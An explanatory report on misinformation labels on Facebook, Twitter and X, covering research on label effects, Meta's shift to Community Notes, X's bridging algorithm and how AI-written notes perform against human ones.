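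A rough calculation suggests that wrongly labeling a true post "false" does more damage than correctly labeling a false one does good, because people believe true posts more to begin with. Pennycook and colleagues' participants gave true headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.53 and false ones 0.22. Assuming a "false" label reduces belief by 27.6%, the average in Martel and Rand's experiments, whether or not the post is false, it would lower belief by about 0.15 for a true post and 0.06 for a false one.

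In the earlier example, software labelled 160 misleading posts and 98 sound ones. On these assumptions, the labels would reduce belief in misleading posts by a total of about 10 units and in sound posts by about 14. For the total reduction to be larger for misleading posts, they would have to make up more than roughly 71% of the posts labelled. The real threshold could be lower, since readers may have other reasons to believe a true post and resist the label. The calculation also treats every post as equally important, which a platform wouldn't do with medical advice.

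### What AI-origin labels show about over-reliance

Labels on AI-made images also test how readers use a notice that doesn't reliably indicate whether a post is true. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked whether the claim in each was true. Half the posts had AI-made images, split evenly between true and false claims, and the other half paired true or false claims with human-made images.

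One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-generated" on every AI-made image. A third group also saw labels, but one in three was wrong, because the researchers left some AI-made images unlabelled and labelled some human-made ones.

The labels said nothing about whether a claim was true, but people used them as if they did:

- Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when there were labels, up from 82.1% without them.
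- They were less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images.
- They were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, as though a missing label vouched for the claim.

People believed 28% of the false claims with or without labels, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They believed 41% of the true claims with labels and 43% without, so labels made them slightly worse overall at telling true from false.

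People relied on the labels even when some were wrong. Participants in the group with mislabelled images more often believed false claims paired with AI-made images, some of which were missing their label.

This evidence applies only partly to misinformation labels. Readers can mistake "AI-generated" for a judgment that a claim is false, which is what "False information" actually means, so misinformation labels have no direct equivalent of the harm to true posts with AI-made images. The researchers also asked people to identify false claims and told them that the platform flagged AI-made images, which encouraged them to use the labels. Few true posts with AI-made images were available online, so the researchers made them by rewriting the captions of false ones.

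Two findings probably carry over. Unlabelled posts gained credibility, as in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, and people followed a simple cue without checking whether it was right. A wrong misinformation label might do more harm than a wrong AI-origin label, since it makes a direct claim about whether the post is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, an experiment on label wording, found that an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations and a "False" label lowered it by 0.23, but the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. "Manipulated" had the largest effect, at 0.27.

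Labels that identify a post as AI-generated can also increase belief in false claims. In 2026, The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reported on an experiment in which 433 people read short science posts, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. A notice that AI had generated the text made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that people may associate machines with objectivity.

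The two experiments had different results for false posts, perhaps because one labelled images and the other labelled text. Labelling a picture of an event as AI-made suggests that the event may not have happened, while labelling text about heart health as AI-written may just make it sound as though it came from a well-informed program. In both experiments, the label made true posts less believable.

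Mistakes could eventually reduce over-reliance on labels by teaching people not to trust them. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, some people said they could tolerate an occasional error, while one said that a single mistake would end their trust. Most survey participants agreed that users lose trust in a labelling system when they learn of its errors. But readers first have to notice that a label is wrong. Someone who doesn't already know how to treat a stroke may follow a bad label on a post about it and never learn that it was a mistake.

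## What happened when Facebook and Twitter labelled posts automatically?

Facebook began labelling false stories in December 2016, and Twitter followed in 2020. Community Notes replaced Twitter's labels after Elon Musk bought the company. Facebook's parent, Meta, withdrew its fact-check labels in the United States in 2025 but still uses them elsewhere.

### Facebook's "disputed" flag

Facebook aimed its first labels, the "disputed" flags, at obvious hoaxes that spammers posted to make money. Each flag linked to the fact-checkers' article. Mosseri, who announced the flags, said flagged stories might appear lower in feeds, anyone sharing one would see a warning, and nobody could turn one into an ad.

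Facebook dropped the flag after a year, and its designers explained why in a post quoted in MarTech's *Facebook will no longer flag fake news link with ‘Disputed’ label*. Because the flag was so eye-catching, Facebook used it only after two fact-checking organisations had rated a story false. Waiting for the second rating delayed the flag, and many stories never got one. Stories that fact-checkers called "partly false" or "unproven" didn't qualify. Readers who saw a flag had to click several times to find out what was wrong with the story. Jeff Smith, one of the designers, admits in IBTimes UK's *Facebook explains why it will no longer use red 'Disputed Flags'* that "it wasn't easy for people to understand exactly what was false."

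Facebook also gave a psychological reason. Lyons cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag may entrench the belief it is meant to correct. In its 2019 post *Navigating ethical design in tech*, the company added that flags had in many cases drawn more attention to the material. The experiments by Pennycook and colleagues give little support to the claim about entrenched beliefs, since the same "disputed" wording slightly lowered belief in false headlines. The slow ratings and extra clicks better explain the flag's failure.

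Facebook's Related Articles, which replaced the flag, put fact-checkers' articles next to false stories. People shared these stories less, but Digital Trends reported that they clicked on them just as often.

### Copying fact-checks to other posts

Facebook then built its labelling around claim matching, and it showed the labelled posts to fewer people.

Facebook's labels became much harder to ignore from October 2019. Screenshots collected by Polny and Wihbey (2021) show that Facebook began hiding pictures and videos rated false behind a blurred grey cover. Readers could open a "See Why" link to the fact-check or click through to the post, which removed both the cover and the warning until they reloaded the page. Posts rated partly false got only a banner along the bottom, as did text-only posts, which Facebook began labelling during 2020. From April 2020, people who tried to share a labelled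 post saw a pop-up with a bright blue "Cancel" button and a muted grey "Share Anyway" button.

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook also labelled posts by topic, without requiring a fact-checker to rate them first. It attached information from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research organisation in Washington, to posts that discussed the election's legitimacy or claimed that lawful voting methods would lead to fraud.

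Facebook (2020) reported that between 1 March and election day it displayed warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content viewed in the United States, or roughly 730,000 a day. The figure covered everything that fact-checkers had debunked, whatever the subject, though journalists often presented it as a count of election misinformation. Facebook's ten US fact-checking partners couldn't have rated anything like that many by hand, so software must have placed nearly all the warnings.

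Over the same months Facebook removed about 265,000 pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram in the United States for breaking its rules on voter interference. There were nearly 700 warnings for every such removal, but the warnings covered far more subjects.

### The copies that software missed

The total of 180 million labelled posts doesn't show what share of the posts that deserved a warning got one, because nobody knows how many were missed. In October 2020, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center searched Facebook and Instagram for posts repeating more than 70 claims that Facebook's fact-checking partners had debunked between 1 and 5 October. They found over 1,100 such posts, and fewer than half had a label (CJR, *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking*, 2020).

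| False or unproven claim | Posts found | Posts with a fact-check label |
|---|---|---|
| A secret plan for forced inoculation | 37 | 26 |
| A photo of bacteria growing from a face mask | 44 | 29 |
| Trump boarded his helicopter with an oxygen concentrator | 41 | About 14 |
| *The Simpsons* had shown Trump in a coffin | 51 | 20 or fewer |
| A meme blaming "other Black kids" for a murder in Chicago | 23 | 2 |

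The software missed posts with small edits. It did not label copies of the *Simpsons* picture that someone had cropped, added a sticker to or posted as a screenshot. The main difference between labelled and unlabelled copies of the Chicago meme was a white border. Another meme listed US states that supposedly had no mask rules, and one version went unlabelled after someone changed "WY" to "Wyoming". One person posted the same thing on both of the company's platforms, but only the Facebook copy had a label.

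The researchers found these posts through their own searches, so the sample isn't random, and the software may have caught some copies later. But 27 oxygen posts still had no label when the researchers checked again a week later.

Fact-checkers did some of the matching themselves. One partner employed someone to attach old fact-checks to new posts, and another often spent a day at the end of the week doing it. This left them less time to check new claims, even though automatic matching should have saved them time.

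### What the figures on clicks and shares mean

Facebook said that labels worked, citing the roughly 95% of users who didn't click through a warning to see the post. Engadget reported the figure in November 2020 from a call with Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the company's safety work.

The figure shows that covers kept many people from seeing the pictures underneath. But people scroll past most of their feeds anyway, especially links to articles. To measure a cover's effect on links, Facebook would have had to show the same links without a cover to a similar group and compare how many people in each group opened them. The figure also excludes banners, which hide nothing, and doesn't measure how many people read the fact-check.

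People who ignored a covered post may not have believed the warning. Researchers at Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and First Draft, a group that studied misinformation, interviewed 34 Americans about labels. In Partnership on AI's *Labeling Misinformation Isn’t Enough. Here’s What Platforms Need to Do Next* (2021), nearly half of the interviewees reacted with scepticism or outrage, all of them Republicans or independents. One belonged to a Facebook group called "Partly False Information", whose members made fun of the labels. The sample is tiny, but the 95% figure would include people who scrolled past a cover in irritation as well as people who trusted the fact-checker.

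Meta also reports how many people start to share a post but stop after seeing a fact-check warning. An experiment on a similar prompt suggests how to interpret such figures. In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) divided Facebook users into two equal groups. When people in one group tried to share a link about COVID-19, accurate or not, they saw a message that gave some facts about the website and directed them to official information. The other group shared as usual.

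People who saw the message cancelled 45.82% of their shares. They pressed the "Go back" button only 4.51% of the time, and otherwise clicked somewhere outside the message. Some may have closed it by accident, and others might have given up anyway at the next step, where Facebook invites users to add their own text. The researchers didn't report how often people in the other group gave up at that step. People also cancelled less often as they got used to the message. Among users who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate was 25 percentage points lower the tenth time than the first, though it levelled off after about five viewings.

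Comparing the two groups gives a better estimate of the effect. Views of posts that fact-checkers had rated as misinformation were 5.25% lower in the group with the message, and 12.90% lower for health links. These are useful gains from one small change, but the 46% figure greatly overstates the prompt's effect. The test probably understates it somewhat, because when someone cancels a share, friends in the other group don't see that share either.

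### Community Notes replace fact-checks in the United States

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and introduce Community Notes, built on X's published algorithm. According to the Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, contributors must link to a source, and readers see a banner that they can click to open the note.

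A Community Note has milder consequences for the author than a fact-check label had. Meta doesn't demote the post, restrict the author's earnings or give the account a strike. But authors can't appeal a note as they could a fact-check, though Meta told the Board it was considering letting them ask for more ratings. Notes can also cover opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers weren't allowed to check. Meta notifies people who had already reposted or commented on the post, so some who saw it before the note appeared may still learn about the correction.

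Meta doesn't accept AI note writers, though contributors may use AI to help word the notes they submit. Software therefore does less than it did under the old programme, and no longer copies a verdict from one post to the next. In September 2025 Meta reported that it had published about 6% of the notes that contributors proposed.

In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) points out how much this reduces the number of labelled posts. In the programme's first year and a half, contributors in the United States produced a little over 50,000 published notes. In the European Union, where fact-checking continues, Meta's reports add up to 49,340,000 labelled items for 2025. Mündges thinks the most likely reason for the gap is matching, since every copy of a noted post needs a new note and new ratings.

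*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), however, reports a Meta spokesperson's claim that Community Notes now labels twice as many US posts a day as the old fact-checking programme did. Contributors publish about 240 notes a day, but in 2020 Facebook was labelling about 730,000 US posts a day. The claim can be right only if Meta is counting the posts that fact-checkers themselves rated and leaving out all the copies.

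Mantzarlis also found Community Notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of AFP, a news agency, had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Under the old programme, a fact-checking partner's verdict would have been enough to trigger a label. The low rate could mean that contributors are busy correcting other falsehoods, and Meta replied that its programme is younger than X's and needs time. Even so, AFP presumably chose claims it considered worth checking, and nearly all of the Instagram posts it checked had no note.

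#### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that became visible on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. He used a language model to sort them by subject, then checked 5% by hand and agreed with the model nine times out of ten. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) were about US politics.

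Some notes corrected politicians, which fact-checkers couldn't do under Meta's old rules, but there were relatively few of these. Many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. These can still get through the bridging algorithm, because people who usually disagree may both like them.

Over those weeks the daily number of notes ranged from 119 to 369. With so few notes, if thousands of people had copied a false claim about voting, very few of the copies would have carried a label unless contributors had written a note for each.

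### Where matched labels still run

Meta's fact-checking partnerships continue outside the United States. The Oversight Board cites press reports that the company renewed its contracts for 2026 but cut the funding.

The programme's weaknesses haven't changed much since the Tow Center's study. Čejková, a researcher at Masaryk University, describes a Czech case in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*. An AI-made video showed a well-known newsreader announcing a cardiologist's death, followed by the cardiologist himself recommending a miracle cure. Demagog, a fact-checking project that works with Meta, flagged it. Meta eventually deleted the video, probably because it bans the promotion of miracle cures, but the account that posted it is active again. Čejková writes that flagged material often comes back slightly altered, which makes it hard for matching software to catch.

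Posts that cross borders can also go unlabelled. Notes that Americans write don't appear to users in other countries, and Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by foreign publishers. Mündges points out that a false story from a US publisher can therefore circulate in Europe without a correction, even if American readers see one.

#### The test in Latin America

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela. People can sign up as contributors. During the test, the public can't see any notes and fact-checking continues. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, asked Meta not to let notes replace professional checks.

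The Oversight Board (2026) made the same request. Earlier that year it had warned against introducing notes in repressive countries, during conflicts and where organised disinformation networks operate, and it said some of the 16 countries clearly have these problems. It also reminded Meta that notes often cite fact-checkers' work. Fact-checkers who lose their funding can't supply the articles that contributors would cite.

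In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), its reply to the March opinion, Meta promised to keep the Board informed about its criteria for expansion. By 10 September the Board still hadn't received the criteria. Mündges adds that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of these countries.

#### A proposal for better labels

Lead Stories, a fact-checking organisation that worked with Facebook in the United States, has proposed redesigning the matched labels in *Reduce, Remove, See Why*, a set of slides on the Oversight Board's website. With the present covers, readers need two clicks to reach the false information and three to reach the true information, so they can see the false post without ever seeing the correction.

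Lead Stories would reverse the order and show the correction at once, in a short sentence such as "This photo was taken in 1984, not last week", followed by the fact-checker's name. One click would open a longer summary. The first notice would leave out words like "false" and "fact check", which put some readers off. Meta would keep the extra step before sharing.

Labels copied by software would include a note that they were copied automatically and might be wrong. A specific correction would also help readers notice when the software has matched the wrong post, as in the stroke example.

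However, the word "false" may account for much of the effect, since Horne's experiment found similar results for different sources. Meta could test this by showing the two versions to different groups of users. Lead Stories concedes that translation, legal questions and limited engineering time may be obstacles.

### Twitter's labels, 2020 to 2022

Twitter wrote rules about kinds of claims and applied them itself, instead of using outside fact-checkers to rate individual posts. Under the COVID-19 rules it announced in May 2020, its response to a claim depended on how certain it was that the claim was wrong and how much harm the claim could do.

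| Kind of claim | Moderate risk of harm | Severe risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (experts have confirmed that it is false) | Label | Removal |
| Disputed (its truth is contested or unknown) | Label | Warning that covers the tweet |
| Unverified (nobody has confirmed it yet) | No action | No action |

Twitter's approach was close to the argument for labelling based on uncertainty and harm. It deleted a tweet only if it was sure the tweet was misleading and worried that it could cause harm, and it labelled much of the rest. It left unverified claims alone even when they might be dangerous, so a new rumour could spread until an authority had ruled on it.

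Later that month Twitter labelled tweets by President Trump for the first time. The tweets were about postal voting, and the label included a link with the words "get the facts". In the autumn Twitter widened its election rules to cover claims that could undermine confidence in the result.

Partnership on AI gives the number of election tweets that Twitter labelled as about 300,000. Twitter's own review, published on 12 November 2020, covers the period from 27 October to 11 November and adds some detail:

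- The labelled tweets made up 0.2% of all tweets about the US election.
- Twitter covered 456 of them with a warning and restricted likes, replies and retweets.
- About 74% of the people who saw the tweets saw them after Twitter had added the label or warning.
- Quote tweets of labelled tweets fell by an estimated 29%, partly because of a prompt that appeared before sharing.

The 74% figure suggests that Twitter labelled posts quickly. On X in 2023, by contrast, about three quarters of a post's reposts had already happened by the time a Community Note appeared. The first figure measures views and the second measures reposts, but the gap is large. Twitter's estimate of the fall in quote tweets is harder to judge, since the company didn't describe the comparison behind it.

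Like Facebook's total, the 300,000 gives no idea of recall, which the Lambretta result suggests was low.

Before Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company had already stopped labelling false claims about the 2020 election, saying that the election was over. On 23 November 2022, it stopped enforcing its COVID-19 rules. Community Notes became the platform's main way of correcting posts.

### Did Twitter's labels reduce sharing?

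Zannettou compared tweets that Twitter had labelled in 2020 with tweets that had no label, and found that the labelled tweets received more engagement. People who responded to them often debunked the claim further or mocked the author, but others repeated the claim with approval.

The comparison can't show that the labels attracted attention, because Twitter chose which tweets to label and had good reason to concentrate on those already spreading. This is a selection effect, in which the labelled group differs from the unlabelled one before any label appears.

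Comparing the retweets of labelled and unlabelled tweets can be misleading about the effect of labels. Suppose the tweets Twitter labels would have averaged 10,000 retweets without labels, and the labels cut this to 7,000. If unlabelled tweets average 500, the labelled tweets still get 14 times as many retweets, even though the labels reduced sharing by 30%.

Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022), in *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, studied only Trump's tweets about the 2020 election, which kept the author and most of the audience the same. They also accounted for whether each tweet was false, since false claims may spread differently whatever the platform does. Overall, they found that a label didn't change how much people shared or engaged with a tweet.

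The label's wording made some difference. Tweets got less engagement when the label's text overlapped with the tweet's words and subject, and replies were less toxic when the label rebutted the claim more strongly. This fits the Lead Stories proposal, because a label about a particular claim has to mention that claim.

Some selection remains even in this design, because Twitter decided which of Trump's tweets to label and how to word the labels, and it probably kept its strongest wording for the tweets that worried it most. Trump was also a very unusual author. His followers had firm opinions about him, newspapers reported on the labels themselves, and Twitter's staff presumably reviewed a president's tweets one by one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an automatic label affects a stranger's post about vaccines.

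Slaughter and colleagues dealt with selection better in their study of Community Notes, where reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. They could do so because X publishes when each note becomes visible, whereas Twitter published no such record for its own labels. The gap between "no change" and 46% may therefore come partly from the methods and partly from the labels, since a Community Note explains what is wrong and Twitter's labels often just offered a link.

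### Comparing the two systems

| | Facebook's matched fact-checks | Twitter's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Software's part | Copied a label to near-identical posts | Helped to find tweets, partly by keywords |
| Who judged the claim | Outside fact-checkers, one post at a time | Twitter, using its own rules and expert sources |
| What readers saw | A cover or banner with a link to the fact-check | Usually a line of text with a link, sometimes a cover |
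| Effect on reach | Strong demotion for posts rated false | Limits on likes and retweets for some tweets |
| What outsiders could study | Totals, and posts they found by searching | Totals, and labelled tweets they collected |

Facebook's design made it clearer who was responsible for a verdict, because each label led back to a named fact-checker and an article. Its software mainly erred by missing copies of fact-checked posts. Twitter's rules covered claims that no fact-checker had rated, but its keyword labels were also applied to tweets unrelated to the rumour.

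Outside researchers learned more from Twitter than from Facebook because they could collect labelled tweets in bulk, which made Zannettou's study and the Lambretta project possible. The Tow Center team had to search for Facebook posts claim by claim. In 2021, Partnership on AI asked platforms to give researchers access to archives of labelled and removed posts.

Meta has since promised to publish Community Notes data comparable to X's. So far it offers a page with about 40 recent notes, and Mantzarlis could collect his 6,519 notes only because that page exposed a fuller data feed. The Oversight Board received some figures on the US programme in confidence.

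The best public figures on Meta's labels now come from Europe, where large platforms report twice a year under a code on disinformation. The code became part of the EU's Digital Services Act in July 2025, according to *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), a review by EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation. The 49 million figure comes from these reports, the latest of which, Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), covers the second half of 2025. Mündges knows of no comparable count for the last years of the US programme, so it is unclear how many labels Americans lost when it ended.

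## How well do the AI-written notes on X work?

Raters on X seem to like AI-written Community Notes slightly better than human ones, but most false posts about divisive subjects still get no visible note.

### The bridging algorithm

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If X simply counted votes, a large group with the same politics could get any note it liked published. Twitter's pilot, Birdwatch, at first published a note when 84% of its ratings were "helpful", and researchers warned that an organised group could exploit the rule.

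Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that they built at Twitter to replace it. The software tries to predict every rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful, using this formula:

predicted rating = *b* + *l* + *q* + (*v* × *w*)

- *b* is the baseline, or how generous raters are overall.
- *l* is the rater's leniency. Someone who approves of nearly everything has a high *l*, so their approval counts for less.
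- *q* is the note's quality, meaning how much raters like it beyond what the other terms explain.
- *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the note's. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.

Nobody tells the software what contributors' politics are. It looks for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, and contributors who tend to agree end up with similar values of *v*. In practice, the scale closely matches left and right. The software then uses *q* alone as the note's score. A note that scores 0.40 or above gets "helpful" status, and one that scores −0.08 or below gets "not helpful" status. Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings", where only contributors can see them.

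Suppose a post says that crime in a city has doubled under its mayor, and contributors propose two notes:

- Note A: "Typical right-wing scaremongering. Police figures show a 4% rise."
- Note B: "Police figures show a 4% rise since the mayor took office."

In this invented example, twenty people rate each note. The baseline is 0.4, all the raters are equally lenient (*l* = 0), and *v* is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

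| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 18 of 18 | 9 of 10 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint (*w*) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score (*q*) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Status | Needs More Ratings | Helpful |

Both notes would have passed the 84% rule. For note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which matches their ratings. Viewpoint explains most of note A's support. Both sides approved of note B equally, so viewpoint explains none of its support and the formula attributes that support to the score.

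Suppose only the 18 left-leaning raters had seen note A. Their approval could come from the note's quality or from its politics, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which. The algorithm therefore penalises large values, and the penalty on *q* is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint. Their ratings differ from the baseline by 0.6, and the total penalty is smallest when the algorithm attributes 0.5 of that gap to viewpoint and 0.1 to quality. The note scores about 0.10 again, despite unanimous approval. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they cared more about precision than recall.

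The software also scores the notes twice. After the first round, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for people who wrote notes removed about half the raters in the pilot. Dropping these raters makes manipulation harder, but it may also encourage people to rate as they expect others to.

The algorithm did better than the 84% rule in a survey of Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw the notes it selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes selected by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a larger survey the following April, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes the algorithm selected reduced agreement by about 26%, and that nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans considered them helpful.

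The formula does not check whether a note is true. The method favours accurate notes only if people who usually disagree are more likely to agree on something true than on something false.

### How an AI writer joins

Anyone with a suitable X account can build an AI note writer, but contributors don't rate its notes until it has passed three automatic checks on 50 of them. Miller and colleagues, who run the largest AI writer, list the requirements:

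- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- The notes must do well enough on ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful by judging whether it addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion.

None of these checks tests whether the notes are accurate. A writer could pass them with neutral, well-sourced notes that misrepresent their sources. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 published a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

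People can write a note about any post, but AI writers have to choose posts from four feeds. X fills these feeds according to how strongly users signal that a post may be misleading. Users can press a button to request a note or signal indirectly, for instance by asking Grok under a post whether it is true.

| Feed | Posts a day | What gets a post in | Median age of posts | Share of posts with helpful human notes that the feed includes |
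|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests, strongest demand | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

New writers get only the Small feed, where the median post is ten hours old. Most reposts happen early, so a correction at that point comes late. Writers earn access to the larger, faster feeds by writing notes that raters approve. Even the posts in the XXL feed account for only 8.1% of views on X.

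X also limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes with "helpful" status minus the number with "not helpful" status, divided by the total number of its recent notes. The main calculation covers 14 days and leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
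| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% raises the limit tenfold. Human contributors don't face this limit, and most would do badly under it. Among their notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% reach helpful status and 9.0% reach "not helpful" status, so their hit rate is 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit about five notes a day. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes on which they reached a decision, the AI writer's limit drops to two a day.

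### X's own AI writer

SpaceXAI's Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and must meet the same quotas. It works in four stages.

1. **Choosing posts.** A model estimates whether a post will end up with a helpful note, using its text, its views and likes, and its author's history. The model discards 83% of the posts in the XXL feed but keeps about three quarters of those on which a human note succeeded. The software works on the newest posts first, which stops a backlog from delaying all of them.
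2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok research each post on the web and on X. One, Grok 4.20, follows detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, needs only brief ones because SpaceXAI gave it extra training on notes that people had found helpful. Each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best. Either version can also decline to write a note.
3. **Rejecting.** One model predicts whether raters will approve the draft. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, looking for repeated mistakes. A third examines screenshots of the post and the sources. If a note says that a video comes from an earlier event, for example, the source has to show that exact video.
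4. **Revising and deleting.** If a note hasn't succeeded after one hour, and again after three, the software tries a different version. A deletion model also checks the ratings every minute once there are at least three, and withdraws notes that will probably fail. It knows how many ratings came from each part of the viewpoint scale, so it can spot a note that only one side likes.

In June, the software received 682,889 posts through the XXL feed and kept 116,649 of them. It drafted notes on 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those, 946 ended up with a helpful note from the Community Writer, or about one in 720 of the posts received.

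Those 946 still add up with the other feeds to a large share of the programme. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced:

| | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes with helpful status | 52% |
| Views of notes with helpful status | 55% |
| Contributors' ratings used | 22% |

Of the ratings given to the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that reached helpful status, compared with 17% for X's top human writers, who make up only 3.5% of note writers. Part of this efficiency comes from deletion, because a note that the software withdraws after four bad ratings can't receive another fifty ratings. Deletion also reduces the number of notes that officially get "not helpful" status. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes as failures in their main comparison, and the Community Writer still has the highest success rate.

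AI and human writers often cover different posts. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had received proposals only from AI writers, 30% only from people, and 28% from both. Miller and colleagues think that where people proposed nothing, they had seen the AI note and were satisfied with it. That probably happens often, but some contributors may never have seen the post, and others may have stopped trying because AI writers usually propose a note first. Where the Community Writer and another writer both wrote notes that stayed up, the Community Writer was first on 60% of those posts.

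The number of notes reaching helpful status each day, counting all writers, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The June figures, by contrast, leave out collaborative notes, a pilot in which users flag a post, a language model drafts a note, and human contributors rate the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this pilot.

### Two evaluations that seem to disagree

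Two outside evaluations compared AI-written notes with human ones and reached seemingly opposite results. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Their AI writer used Grok for research and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, analysed seven months of public data on every AI writer.

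| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2025 to January 2026 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| AI notes | 1,614, from one writer | 31,464, from 24 writers |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts | About 392,000, on any post |
| AI notes that reached helpful status | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes that reached helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |

AI notes did worse than human notes in the first comparison and twice as well in the second.

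Most of the conflict comes from which posts people write about. Human notes reached helpful status twice as often on the posts in Li and Bakker's study as across X. Users had asked for notes on those posts, so the posts were probably more visible and more clearly needed one. Elsewhere, people write many notes on obscure posts, and those notes will never collect ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for helpful status.

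Overall success rates can be misleading when people and AI write notes on different posts. Suppose people write 30% of their notes on requested posts, where 18% succeed, and 70% on other posts, where 5% succeed. Their overall success rate is 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 5% = 8.9%. An AI writer that works only on requested posts and succeeds 13% of the time looks better overall, even though people succeed more often on those posts. The 30% and 5% are invented, but they reproduce R Street's overall figure for human writers.

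R Street's human total also includes notes arguing that a post is *not* misleading, which AI writers can't submit. These make up about 18% of human notes. Even if none succeeded, excluding them would raise the human success rate only to about 10.8%, so they explain little of the gap.

Human notes may have done better than AI notes on the same posts partly because they were usually written earlier. Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait for users to request a note, and on the 814 posts that had both kinds, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible to raters for longer, and human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

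Having few ratings also lowers a note's score. The penalty that pulls *q* towards zero stays the same size, while each new rating adds evidence that can outweigh it. If a late note gets fewer ratings, it can therefore stay below 0.40 when an identical early one would have passed. Li and Bakker found no sign that AI notes got fewer ratings than human notes written at about the same time.

They allowed for these differences in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings. Raters in the political centre rated AI notes about ten percentage points higher than human ones, though the advantage shrank towards both extremes. Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Slightly more AI notes also reached helpful status (2.40% against 1.89%), but that difference could be due to chance.

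The AI notes' advantage over human notes looks small in cases where the same person rated both on one post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both notes the same rating. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

R Street Institute tried another way to deal with the shortage of ratings, counting only notes that had reached a verdict. By this measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. But notes that one side likes and the other rejects usually stay at "Needs More Ratings", so the measure leaves out many of the cases in which bridging failed. It also doesn't correct for the choice of posts.

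R Street estimates that about 6,200 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would reach helpful status if enough contributors rated them. That estimate is probably too high. Miller and colleagues point out that contributors can skip notes they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings can itself be a mild sign of disapproval.

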